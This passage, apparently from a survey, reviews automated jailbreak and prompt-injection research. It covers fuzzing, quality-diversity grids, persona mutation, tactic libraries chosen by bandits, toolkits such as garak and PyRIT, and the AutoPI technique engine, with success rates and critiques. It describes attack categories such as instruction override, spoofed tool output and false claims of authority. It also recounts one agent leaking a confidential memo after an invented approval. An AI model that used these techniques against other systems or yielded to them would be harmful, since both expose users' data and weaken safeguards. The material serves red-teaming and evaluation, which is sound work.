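Yu and colleagues chose the best templates using the same 100 questions that they report results on, so the percentages in the last two columns are optimistic. They avoided this in a transfer test, which used 100 new questions and templates developed on three models. At least one of the best five templates worked on every question for ChatGPT, on over 90% for Claude 2 and on over 60% for GPT-4. The team also had ChatGPT rewrite the best human template five times with no feedback. The rewrites did about as well as the human originals, so GPTFuzzer's gain came from the feedback and the range of operators.

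All these targets date from 2023 and are several generations older than Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The seeds are just as old, and *NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) notes that developers have probably patched the famous jailbreaks of that period. GPTFuzzer's success rates are therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable current models are. The comparison between starting pools is more likely to hold, although nobody has shown that failed seeds would recover as well against a current model.

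### One cell for each risk and style

GPTFuzzer's reward counts only successes, so its pool can fill up with variations on one good idea. Quality-diversity search, a method from evolutionary computing, deals with this by comparing each attack only with others of the same kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied it to jailbreaks. Its archive is a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for that combination.

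This example uses a smaller archive with invented scores. Each letter stands for an attack, and each number is a safety classifier's estimate of the probability that the target's reply was unsafe.

| | Role play | Misspellings | Appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A (0.9) | B (0.3) | C (0.4) |
| Hacking | D (0.5) | E (0.1) | F (0.8) |
| Hate speech | G (0.2) | H (0.4) | I (0.3) |

In the first update, the program picks a parent at random, say A, and a cell to improve. It favours cells with low scores, so it chooses hacking with misspellings. A language model rewrites A to concern hacking, then adds misspellings to produce attack J. The target answers J, and a judge decides whether that reply is more unsafe than the reply to E. It is, with a score of 0.7, so J replaces E, and A stays in its cell.

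In the second update, J is the parent and the cell is hacking with an appeal to authority. The rewritten attack, K, scores 0.7. The program discards K because the cell already holds F, which scored 0.8, even though K scored higher than six of the nine attacks in the archive.

Coverage depends on whether we count cells that contain an attack or cells that score above 0.6. All nine cells had an attack from the start, but the number scoring above 0.6 rose only from two to three. The number of cells also overstates the number of techniques, since the nine cells contain three styles and Samvelyan and colleagues' 100 cells contain ten.

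After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the attacks in the archive drew unsafe replies from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% did so from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The program discarded any new attack whose wording was too close to its parent's, which removed about 24% of them. Without this filter, the success rate on Llama 2 rose to 99%, but a measure of shared wording across the archive nearly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.79, because the program reused the same effective prompts in many cells. A full grid therefore doesn't guarantee variety, especially as the program records the style it requested for each attack without checking that the finished text matches.

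The 92% also depends on counting any unsafe reply as a success. Samvelyan and colleagues ran a harder test with 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 specific harmful behaviours. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, counted 66 successful prompts across 41 behaviours, while the benchmark's own classifier counted eight prompts across seven behaviours.

The team then trained Llama 2 to refuse the attacks in 12 archives. The success rate of attacks from three archives it hadn't seen fell from 92% to 0.3%. Testing only on stored attacks would have made the training look almost perfect, but when the team ran the whole search again on the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%.

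### Many attacks per cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold more than one attack. It scores each reply separately and keeps every attack that scores above 0.6, so both F and K would stay in the example. Against one small model it collected 10,418 attacks, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Much of that difference comes from the storage rule, because Rainbow Teaming keeps only one attack per cell. The two methods' attacks were about equally varied in wording, but Dang and colleagues measured this using one attack per cell, so it is unknown how varied the full set of 10,418 is.

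RainbowPlus also had much higher success rates than Rainbow Teaming, but the tests used a weak version of Rainbow Teaming. It reached only 36% to 47% on Llama 3.1 8B, far below the 92% its developers had reported on the closely related Llama 3 8B. Dang and colleagues used a much smaller model to write the mutations and ran half as many rounds as the developers had.

RainbowPlus succeeded on an average of 81.1% of HarmBench's 400 requests across 12 models, using about ten variants per request. Its average success rate was 93.8% on the ten small open models, but it reached only 29.0% on GPT-4o Mini and 6.0% on GPT-4.1 Nano. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that refines its strategies during a warm-up phase, reached 20.5% on GPT-4.1 Nano.

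Newer tools still use such grids to report coverage. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tests AI agents, the first 500 successful attacks covered all nine risks and all 12 strategies. They filled more than 95 of at most 108 risk-strategy pairings for attacks that start from the agent's internal state, and more than 65 for attacks from its surroundings. However, Dang and colleagues acknowledge that people have to define the risks and styles in advance. A grid therefore can't reveal a technique that nobody listed.

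### Personas

Mutation can also vary who appears to be asking. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added personas to RainbowPlus, so that the mutating model rewrote each prompt as a particular person might. Some personas were experts in manipulation and others were ordinary users. The researchers wrote four and had a model generate others to suit each prompt. Each condition had 200 rounds of ten mutations against GPT-4o.

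| Condition | Prompts that succeeded | Rounds with a success | Diversity of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 44% | 0.61 |
| With a political strategist | 18% | 60% | 0.49 |
| With a historical revisionist | 28% | 78% | 0.51 |
| With a stay-at-home mother | 13% | 45% | 0.60 |
| With a yoga instructor | 13% | 40% | 0.54 |
| With generated experts | 23% | 47% | 0.62 |
| With generated ordinary users | 15% | 46% | 0.67 |

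The historical revisionist persona had the highest success rate, but RainbowPlus already had a style that moved requests into the past, and historical terms dominated its successful prompts even without personas. The persona seems to have concentrated the search on a technique that already worked and made the prompts somewhat less varied. Generated expert personas doubled the share of successful prompts, mostly by producing about twice as many working prompts in each successful round as RainbowPlus alone. The share of rounds with a success hardly changed.

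Generated personas of ordinary users had a smaller effect on success but gave the most varied wording. Without RainbowPlus's risks and styles, attacks using these personas succeeded only 8% of the time, less than RainbowPlus alone. GPT-4o was also the mutating model and the judge in these tests, so its blind spots could have affected all three roles. Deng and colleagues add that the personas can be stereotypical and don't reproduce what real people with those backgrounds would try.

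A later version of the work, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), let people write the personas. Eleven practitioners used an interface that suggested mutations based on the personas they wrote. The suggestions led participants to consider approaches they wouldn't have thought of, even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely. Participants writing in the first person were more reluctant to make a request more harmful, so the way a tool asks for a persona can affect how harmful people make their requests.

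### How far mutation gets from its seeds

Yu and colleagues concede that GPTFuzzer's templates often share expressions and structure, and that new patterns of attack are hard to find this way. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, measured this kind of narrowing in a tool designed to prevent it. The tool sorts similar prompts into groups, called species, and uses the groups to choose parent prompts. Shelar and Desell tried four ways of forming species, with ten runs of 2,000 evaluations each, all starting from the same 50 prompts. The highest-scoring prompts became less diverse in meaning in all four. One version ended up with mostly variants of a few seed topics, yet its median score tied for the highest, so the narrowing couldn't be detected from the scores alone.

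Long chains of mutations can also lose a seed's original meaning, so *EMBERS* (2026), which tests AI research assistants, limits both how often it reuses a seed and how many mutations it applies in succession. The fuzzer in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) checks each new prompt for changed intent and near-duplicates before adding it to the pool. These checks keep the test valid, but they also keep the search closer to the fuzzer's 97 seeds.

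Supporters of mutation can argue that merging seeds produces attacks that rewording can't. When Yu and colleagues allowed only one operator at a time, Crossover did best, with a top template that worked on 47% of questions, compared with 32% for Rephrase. Part of this may be due to length, since Expand came second and Shorten last. All five operators together reached 60%. Rainbow Teaming also did better when it moved attacks between cells than when it improved each cell separately. These results show that combining known techniques makes attacks more successful, although the combination is not itself a new technique.

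A mutating model also draws on what it learned in training, and some tools need no human-written attacks. *PAPILLON* (2024) starts with an empty pool and has a model write the first attempts. Rainbow Teaming's safety tests started in a similar way but still relied on human ideas. People chose the ten risks and ten styles in its grid, and wrote examples of each style in the instructions for the mutating model to imitate.

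A very large collection of seeds can also widen the search. Pai and colleagues gave their tool more than 128,000 adversarial prompts and let it either mutate a prompt or move to a different part of the collection. On a severity scale from 0 to 100, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 54.8 with mutation alone, 42.9 with exploration alone and 79.8 with both. Each average comes from one run of ten rounds, and the scores under exploration alone ranged from 3 to 100, so the exact differences mean little. As expected, mutation alone kept altering a poor prompt because it had no way to leave it. Pai and colleagues say that even with this many seeds, coverage depends on how varied the seeds are and on the operators.

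None of these studies tested that limit directly. A direct test would remove every seed that uses a particular technique, along with any mention of it in the instructions, and check whether mutation still produces that technique.

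## Libraries of tactics and transforms, and how combinations are chosen

A fuzzer stores whole attacks and alters their text. Some newer tools instead extract and store the tactics behind known attacks, then have a model combine those tactics into new attacks. A tactic here is a short description of a way to frame or disguise a request, such as presenting it as fiction. A library of a few thousand tactics allows far more combinations than anyone could test, so a tool's results depend heavily on how it chooses among them.

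### Tactics mined from real users

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) built such a library from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations whose users had not been asked to attack anything. The researchers took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged and sent the prompts to a model with light safety training. They kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful reply, because the model would usually have refused a plain harmful request.

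They then read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 went through the full set, separated the plain request in each prompt from its disguise, and listed the tactics it recognised along with any new ones. It found 105,438 instances of tactics, about six per prompt. Merging those with similar definitions left 5,688 clusters. Earlier work had not systematically documented some of the tactics, such as putting a disclaimer before harmful content and hiding harm in humour.

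To create an attack, WildTeaming picks several tactics at random and prompts Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, to rewrite a harmful request using them. Two classifiers reject rewrites that have gone off topic or become harmless, and the model generates another.

WildTeaming's random combinations of tactics broke GPT-4 on 79.9% of 159 HarmBench requests. PAIR, in which an attacker model revises its own attempts after each reply, reached 78.6%. WildTeaming was better at finding several different attacks on the same request. The researchers measured how often each method found from one to five dissimilar successful attacks within 30 attempts, then averaged the five rates. WildTeaming scored 60.1% and PAIR 44.9%.

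### Choosing combinations with a bandit

WildTeaming doesn't learn from its results, so a success doesn't make it more likely to try something similar. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the US bank Capital One, 2026) keeps WildTeaming's material but replaces the random draw with a program that learns.

The library contained 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. Combining each request with every ordered pair of tactics gives 50,500 × 13,311², or about 8.9 trillion combinations, and roughly half that if order is ignored. The main experiments used only one tactic per attack, which leaves 672 million combinations, and 10,000 attempts cover about 0.0015% of them. The program therefore has to predict which untried combinations will work.

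It does this with a contextual bandit. Like GPTFuzzer's selection rule, a bandit algorithm divides its attempts between options that have done well and ones it has hardly tried. A contextual bandit also uses a description of each option, so it can apply what it learned from one option to similar ones. Here the description is an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Zymet and colleagues reduced each request and each tactic to ten numbers.

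Each attempt has five steps:

1. The program draws 500 random pairs of a request and a tactic.
2. A small neural network with 2,201 weights estimates the expected reward μ of each pair and the uncertainty σ² of that estimate. The program then draws a random score from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.
3. The pair with the highest score goes to Mixtral 8x7B, which writes the attack.
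4. The target replies, and Llama Guard 2 judges whether the exchange is unsafe.
5. The verdict updates the network. If the attack succeeded, the program blocks that exact pair from further use.

The uncertainty is σ² = λ gᵀU⁻¹g. The vector g measures how much the network's estimate for a pair would change if its weights changed slightly, and the matrix U accumulates this information from earlier attempts. Uncertainty therefore falls for pairs that resemble those already tried. The setting λ controls how widely the random scores spread and so how much the program explores.

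Suppose a familiar pair has an expected reward of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an unfamiliar pair has 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The unfamiliar pair scores higher about 26% of the time. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.01, with everything else unchanged, makes both standard deviations ten times smaller, so the unfamiliar pair almost never scores higher.

Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 attempts for each combination of target and method. They set λ to 1 for the exploratory bandit, and for the other bandit they set it to 0.1 against Mistral-7B and 0.01 against the two Llama models. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the number of different requests among the successes in brackets.

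| Target | Random combination | Bandit, λ = 1 | Bandit, lower λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the bandit more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate on all three targets, but this held only with the lower λ. Against Llama 3 70B, that setting produced five times as many successes as random combination, from only 22% more requests. A team collecting examples for safety training might prefer the exploratory setting, which succeeded less often but across a wider range of requests.

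### Better requests or better tactics

The lower-λ bandit concentrated on certain kinds of request but hardly narrowed its choice of tactics. Against Mistral-7B, it used about 480 different tactics in every 500 successes, almost as many as random combination did. Zymet and colleagues suggest that the targets are guarded against particular kinds of request more than particular kinds of tactic. If so, much of the bandit's advantage may come from choosing requests that the target was already more willing to fulfil. Finding those requests helps a developer identify gaps in safety training, but it is less useful to a tester with a fixed list of requests.

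Random combination was slightly less successful with three tactics per attack than with one, and its success rate fell to 25.0% on Mistral-7B and 17.7% on Llama 3.3 70B. The bandit's success rate on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55.8% to 37.1%, but its successful attacks covered 2,725 requests instead of 1,900.

A further test used a fixed set of requests from HarmBench, so the bandit could choose only the tactic. It first trained for 10,000 attempts on WildTeaming's material, then had up to 150 attempts at each of 400 requests. It succeeded on 100% of them against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama 3 70B. The comparison figures for AutoDAN-Turbo, 97.6% and 67.2%, come from that system's own paper.

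If every request were equally hard and the 150 attempts were independent, a 1.8% success rate per attempt would be enough to break 93.4% of requests. The comparison also doesn't include choosing tactics at random for the same 150 attempts, so it can't show how much the bandit's choices contributed.

What the bandit learned carried over between models. Zymet and colleagues trained it on one target, then ran it for 5,000 attempts on another without further training. With the lower λ, a bandit trained on Llama 3 70B succeeded in 55.5% of attempts on Mistral-7B, close to the 56.7% for one trained on Mistral-7B itself. A bandit trained on Mistral-7B succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama 3 70B, well below the 45.0% for one trained there but nearly three times the 8.8% for random combination. The comparison with bandits trained on the target slightly favours the transferred ones, which had finished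 training before the count began, while the others' figures include early attempts, when they had learned little. Transfer followed a similar pattern in Gray Swan's arena, where attacks that beat the more resistant models transferred best.

All three targets are open models that newer models surpassed long ago. Each run of 10,000 attempts took 70 to 120 hours of GPU time, most of it used to run the attacker, target and judge.

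### Toolkits of transforms

Red teams also use libraries of ready-made code. Many entries are transforms, which are functions that take a prompt and return an altered version. A transform might translate the prompt into another language or encode it in Base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A transform with a fixed rule always gives the same output for the same prompt, while one that calls a language model produces more natural and varied text.

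garak, an open-source tool from the chip company NVIDIA, works like a scanner for computer networks. *garak* (2024) compares it to Nmap, which finds the machines on a network by sending them data and analysing the responses. In garak, "probes" send prompts to the system under test and "detectors" examine the replies. "Generators" connect garak to the system, and "buffs" alter prompts on the way.

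PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, can apply a chain of transforms to a prompt and send it once, or use several models to write, refine and score a whole conversation. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) found that garak relied mainly on fixed attacks and string-matching detectors, whereas PyRIT used language models as judges. String matching takes little compute and gives repeatable results, but it can miss a harmful reply in unexpected wording.

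*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) credits PyRIT with moving Microsoft's red team from entirely manual probing to manual work supported by automation. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so automated repeats also help the team estimate how often a failure will occur. Microsoft has since built an "AI Red Teaming Agent" on PyRIT and offers it to customers of its Foundry platform (Microsoft, 2025).

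### An agent that runs the toolkit

Someone using PyRIT or garak directly has to know which attacks suit the target and write code or commands to run them. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, give this work to a language-model agent built at Dreadnode. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses an attack strategy, transforms and a scoring method, writes a Python script to run them, and collects the results. Its catalogue has more than 45 attack strategies (including GPTFuzzer and Rainbow Teaming), 450 transforms and 130 scoring methods.

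The team tested the agent on Llama Scout, a model that Meta released in April 2025, with 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. The agent used three strategies: TAP, a related method called GAP, and Crescendo, which gradually moves a conversation from harmless questions to harmful ones. It ran them with four transforms and with none. In about three hours it carried out 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, and reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 85%. The catalogue allows about 20,000 pairings of a strategy with a transform, and this test used 12.

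The 85% appears to come from dividing 573 "findings", meaning attacks that scored at least 0.3 out of 1, by 674 attacks. However, the platform classed only 401 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals, so at least 152 of the findings must be attacks it classed as refusals. The success rates for individual strategies also use some other unit, because TAP, GAP and Crescendo scored 96%, 100% and 100%, and no average of those three can be 85%.

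Most of the success didn't depend on transforms. Attacks with no transform succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 75% for Base64. Two transforms that gave the target a role or persona succeeded 100% of the time.

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Its blind spots could therefore affect the attacks and the scores, as with GPT-4o in the persona tests. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make errors. Their platform lets people correct individual verdicts, then recalculates the totals.

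In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda says the agent running the tests sometimes refuses because its underlying model treats the user's goal as harmful. Models with strong safety training decline to prepare attacks involving sensitive subjects such as self-harm or chemical weapons. The team chose Kimi for this reason. These refusals can leave gaps in the categories where a failure would be most serious, and a report that doesn't record the refusals could make the target look safe there.

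The article also points out that results on a mid-sized model from 2025 are weak evidence of how the agent would do against current frontier systems. No controlled comparison supports the claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, and Dheekonda and colleagues say a full assessment would take days. Dheekonda still considers skilled people better at finding new chains of exploits and at social engineering that depends heavily on context.

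A fairer test of such tools would run them all on the same targets and check the outcomes independently. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides 46 scenarios for this in ten open-source agent applications, with software to connect PyRIT, the Dreadnode agent and two other tools. Separate programs check whether a protected secret leaked or a forbidden action took place. So far the team has reported only two runs, both using Crescendo with a tool called Promptfoo.

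In one run, ten messages failed to get a coding agent to reveal a password-like key. In the other, an office assistant refused to share a confidential memo without authorisation. The attacker then claimed to have approval and invented a quotation from a project lead. One message later, the assistant obtained the figures from another agent and posted them to the group. Crescendo worked there because the attacker model responded to the assistant's demand for authorisation. Whether a catalogued technique works can thus depend on the model applying it, so a failure doesn't prove that the target resists the technique.

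### Adding attacks from research papers

A fixed library becomes outdated as developers patch known attacks and researchers publish new ones. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) automates the updates. One agent searches an academic database for jailbreak papers from the past year. It ranks them by how new each method is, how much it differs from attacks already in the library, and how well it reportedly works. It then proposes attacks that need no access to the target's weights, along with combinations of ideas from several papers.

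Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns the proposals into code and tests each one on a subset of HarmBench. If an attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the agent revises it. A second agent chooses attacks from the library for each request, using a record of which attacks and combinations have worked before.

The library began with four attacks designed by people, including PAIR, and the system added eight. Some of these came from published work, such as putting a request in the past tense, and others were new and used logic puzzles or obscure cultural references. Zhou, Wu and colleagues then compared AutoRedTeamer with other methods on 240 HarmBench requests. The last two columns count calls to language models in the Llama test.

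| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Calls per test case | Calls in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% | 53% | 4% | 26 | None listed |
| TAP | 60% | 66% | 5% | 762 | None listed |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 76% | 2% | 8 | 60,000 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 28% | 14 | 82 |

AutoRedTeamer did best on Llama and Claude, while AutoDAN-Turbo did better on GPT-4o. The paper's claim of a 46% lower cost matches the comparison with PAIR, which needed 26 calls per test case to AutoRedTeamer's 14. AutoDAN-Turbo needed even fewer calls per test case but far more in advance. On these figures, its total would fall below AutoRedTeamer's only after about 10,000 test cases.

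AutoRedTeamer's attack success rate on Llama 3.1 70B rose modestly, from 75% with only the four human-designed attacks to 82% when it also used the eight it had added. With only those eight, the rate was 78%. These results may slightly overstate the value of the new attacks, since the system had developed them using part of the same benchmark.

The 78% shows that a program can build a useful library without a person writing the code for each attack. But most of the ideas came from people, through the papers the program searched. The attacks it invented were a small part of the library, and the results don't separate their effect from that of the published attacks.

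### How many techniques a library contains

The number of entries in a library depends heavily on how finely its makers divide them. WildTeaming reports 5,688 clusters of tactics, while Zymet and colleagues worked with 13,311 tactics from the same project. They grouped the tactics that had worked for the exploratory bandit on Llama 3 70B into nine families, such as role play, fictional framing and obfuscation, and the successful requests into 14 groups. That gives at most 126 pairings of family and group, similar to the 100 cells in Rainbow Teaming's grid.

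Having a model label the tactics in each attack doesn't reliably show how varied the attacks are. WildTeaming also tested AutoDAN, which evolves new jailbreaks from human-written ones. AutoDAN's successful attacks on four open models were nearly identical in meaning, with an average similarity above 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. Yet WildTeaming counted 36 to 40 clusters of tactics in them, compared with 27 to 30 in PAIR's much more varied attacks.

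Catalogues of transforms have the same problem. Dreadnode lists both ROT13 and the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. ROT13 is a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13. Dreadnode's catalogue also includes some of PyRIT's transforms. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, PyRIT added techniques from garak in version 1.0.0 (July 2026). Adding up the sizes of several libraries would therefore count some techniques more than once.

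A more serious limit is that an attacker using a library can only combine the tactics already in it. WildTeaming collected its tactics from single-turn conversations, so its library lacks multi-turn tactics, which most of the successful human jailbreaks in the Scale AI study relied on. A bandit choosing from WildTeaming's library for a single message can't produce a multi-turn attack, however many attempts it has.

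This limit would matter less if most new attacks were combinations of old ones. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas and colleagues (2026) extracted a dictionary of basic skills from 32 attack papers published over two years. They found that a few earlier skills were enough to explain attacks left out of the dictionary, and that the explanations improved as the dictionary covered more skills. Training a model on varied combinations of these skills also made it substantially better at resisting unfamiliar jailbreaks, including multi-turn ones.

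Those results are good evidence that new jailbreaks share many components with old ones. But describing a published attack in terms of earlier skills is much easier than picking the right combination out of trillions beforehand. The explanations also depend on the dictionary having good coverage. *RedDarwin* (2026) tries to extend its library by combining existing skills and searching for new ones, although the search still draws on its existing skills and results.

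## A catalogue of techniques searched one by one: AutoPI

AutoPI, the technique engine that Damianakis and Psounis built at the University of Southern California, tries every technique on a list of 132 in each scenario, so it doesn't have to choose among trillions of combinations. It writes one injection for each technique and then reworks the ones that fail.

### The PIAtlas taxonomy

The entries come from PIAtlas, a taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis (2026) set out in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey paper). They held the attacker's request constant and identified six other parts of the injected text that an attacker could change to make a model comply. Each part is a class, each technique in a class is one way of changing that part, and each sub-technique is a recognisable form that the technique takes in real attacks.

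| Class | Part of the injection that changes | Examples of techniques | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Manipulation | The instruction itself | Overriding earlier instructions, indirect phrasing | 7 | 26 |
| Structural Spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | Fake tool results, invented dialogue | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | How easy the text is to inspect | Encoding, switching language | 8 | 29 |
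| Social Engineering | The reason to comply | Claims of authority, urgency | 7 | 32 |
| Scenario Framing | The situation in which the model judges the request | Personas, fiction | 4 | 13 |
| Output Coercion | The form of the reply | Forbidding a refusal, forcing a format | 3 | 18 |

In the gardening newsletter, for example, the request is always to add the tulip entry. A planted sentence that claims in ordinary prose to come from the worker's manager is social engineering, one that imitates the format of a system message is structural spoofing, and one in French is obfuscation. PIAtlas does not classify injections by the attacker's goal, where the text is hidden or how the attacker found the wording. Adding a calendar entry and stealing an inbox therefore count as the same technique if the attacker built both injections the same way.

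Damianakis and Psounis describe the six classes as an approximation that new attacks could overturn. They classified the 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes themselves and found none that required a seventh class. The published list has 131 sub-techniques, and AutoPI adds one for strings of meaningless characters.

### Seed, sweep and rework

AutoPI uses one language model to write injections and judge failures. In all the tests this was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The search on each scenario has three phases:

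1. **Try a seed.** The first attempt is a fixed text, if the tester has one. On AgentDojo this is a ready-made attack that presents the attacker's goal as an important note to act on before the user's task.
2. **Write one attack per sub-technique.** The model receives the user's task, the attacker's goal, and a definition and example of the sub-technique, and writes one short line. The sweep starts with the techniques that Damianakis and Psounis expected to work best, including most of structural spoofing, and leaves obfuscation until near the end.
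3. **Rework the failures.** The judge reads a condensed record of what the agent did, picks a reason for the failure from a fixed list and adds one factual sentence. It doesn't propose a fix. The model then writes a variant that takes a different angle but stays within the same sub-technique.

The full version stops at the first success and reworks each failed line up to three times, so the limit is 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario. In one Slack scenario, the user wants the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, and the attacker wants it to send the colleague a phishing link. The seventh attempt succeeded with a line on the article's page that looked like an error message.

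### Why untested techniques matter

Damianakis and Psounis express the risk of missing a target's weakest point as an inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the target survives the best possible attacker restricted to class c. If C is the set of all classes and a tester tries only a subset S, then

min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C

because the lowest value in part of a set can't be lower than the lowest value in the whole set. Suppose a target survives 90% of scenarios against instruction manipulation, 85% against social engineering and 40% against structural spoofing. A tester who leaves out structural spoofing would report a worst case of 85%. Google found a gap of this kind when it restricted an attacker to a single technique.

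Even the minimum over all classes can overstate robustness, because a real attacker can switch between classes. If obfuscation succeeds in 30 of 100 scenarios and personas succeed in a different 30, the target resists each class in 70% of scenarios but resists an attacker who tries both in only 40%.

Measuring R_c would take a strong attacker for every class, so Damianakis and Psounis instead measure technique coverage in the stricter sense, counting a class, technique or sub-technique once it has produced a successful injection against the target. Two invented attackers show how it can disagree with the attack success rate (ASR):

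| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Techniques that worked | 2 of 34 | 20 of 34 |
| ASR | 70% | 50% |
| Technique coverage | 6% | 59% |

Attacker A gives the better estimate of how many scenarios are vulnerable, which is at least 70. Attacker B is more useful to a developer who wants attacks to train on, because training on A's attacks could reduce A's success rate to zero while at least 18 of B's techniques still worked. Trained attackers tend to end up like A because of mode collapse.

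B's coverage may be less impressive than it looks, because a technique counts the same whether it worked once or hundreds of times. One technique could have broken 31 scenarios and each of the other 19 only one.

### Results against three rivals

Damianakis and Psounis attacked Qwen3.6-35B on almost all of AgentDojo's 949 scenarios, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, on a sample of 97. They compared AutoPI with three other adaptive attackers. PIMiner first builds a library of strategies by attacking a training target, here Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo itself. Climbing the Hill (CtH) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against increasingly resistant targets. AutoDojo, from Ma and colleagues, needs no training but doesn't support AgentDojo's hardest suite, the office suite.

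They also ran two reduced versions of AutoPI. One does the sweep without reworking anything, and the other only reworks the seed, up to 600 times.

| Attacker | Techniques that worked on Qwen | Qwen scenarios broken | Without the office suite | Haiku scenarios broken | GPU-seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | 5 of 34 | 10.4% | 24.6% | 4 of 97 | – |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% | 81.7% | 5 of 97 | 14.5 |
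| CtH | 21 | 84.1% | 96.9% | 5 of 97 | at least 4.7 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | – | 62.2% | 4 of 57 | 2.9 |
| AutoPI, sweep only | 26 | 24.4% | 50.8% | 5 of 97 | 0.6 |
| AutoPI, full | 31 | 42.9% | 73.6% | 6 of 97 | 0.6 |
| AutoPI, seed reworked | 20 | 68.2% | 86.9% | 6 of 97 | 0.6 |

In the tests of success rate on Qwen, each rival except AutoDojo had roughly the computing budget of a full AutoPI run, including its share of any training. AutoDojo had about three times that budget, which gave it an advantage in reaching its 62.2% success rate. The technique counts come from longer runs, in which every rival exceeded its share of the budget.

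The full version of AutoPI covered the widest range of techniques, but CtH broke about twice as many scenarios with fewer techniques. More than 99% of CtH's successful injections included a claim of authority. Six techniques worked only for AutoPI, including encoding, fiction and switching languages. Three worked only for a competing attacker: splitting the instruction into fragments, rewording it and appealing to emotion. AutoPI tried all three without success, so a technique that fails in a one-by-one search may still work for an attacker that writes better injections.

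AutoPI's lead in the number of techniques shrinks when each attacker has the same number of successes. In samples of 98 successes, the full version of AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4, compared with 31 and 22 overall. Many of AutoPI's additional techniques therefore worked only a few times.

Damianakis and Psounis report that, against Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's ASR was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals' and its class coverage 25% to 400% higher. The difference in ASR is only one or two scenarios. AutoPI covered five classes, compared with four for CtH and one for AutoDojo, but these counts come from just four to six successes per method. The seed alone broke four scenarios and accounts for five of the nine techniques credited to the full version. Up to 528 further attempts per scenario broke only two more.

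AutoPI costs little per attempt because it writes one short line, whereas PIMiner writes about 10,000 tokens. But CtH broke about twice as many Qwen scenarios as the full AutoPI on the same budget, so it cost about half as much per broken scenario. That comparison depends on CtH's training cost, which Damianakis and Psounis estimated by extrapolating from one of its three training stages and consider a lower bound.

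### Strong seed, weak seed and full sweep

Damianakis and Psounis tested how much a good seed helps by using the same seed text on two benchmarks. AgentDojo's designers wrote the text for their own scenarios, and it breaks 10.4% of those unaided. It breaks none of the 41 scenarios from Gray Swan's contest that make up the second benchmark, IPI Arena. Each approach had up to 529 attempts per scenario against Qwen3.6-35B.

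| Benchmark | Approach | Scenarios broken | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (strong seed) | Rework the seed | 67.0% | 20 of 34 techniques |
| AgentDojo | Full sweep and rework | 42.9% | 31 of 34 techniques |
| IPI Arena (weak seed) | Rework the seed | 12 of 41 | 3 of 6 classes |
| IPI Arena | Full sweep and rework | 14 of 41 | 4 of 6 classes |

Reworking a strong seed broke far more scenarios than the sweep, but its variants stayed close to the seed. About 99% of the successful variants kept at least one of the seed's techniques, and all 20 techniques that reworking produced had appeared by the hundredth attempt. The sweep had found 24 techniques by then and later found seven more.

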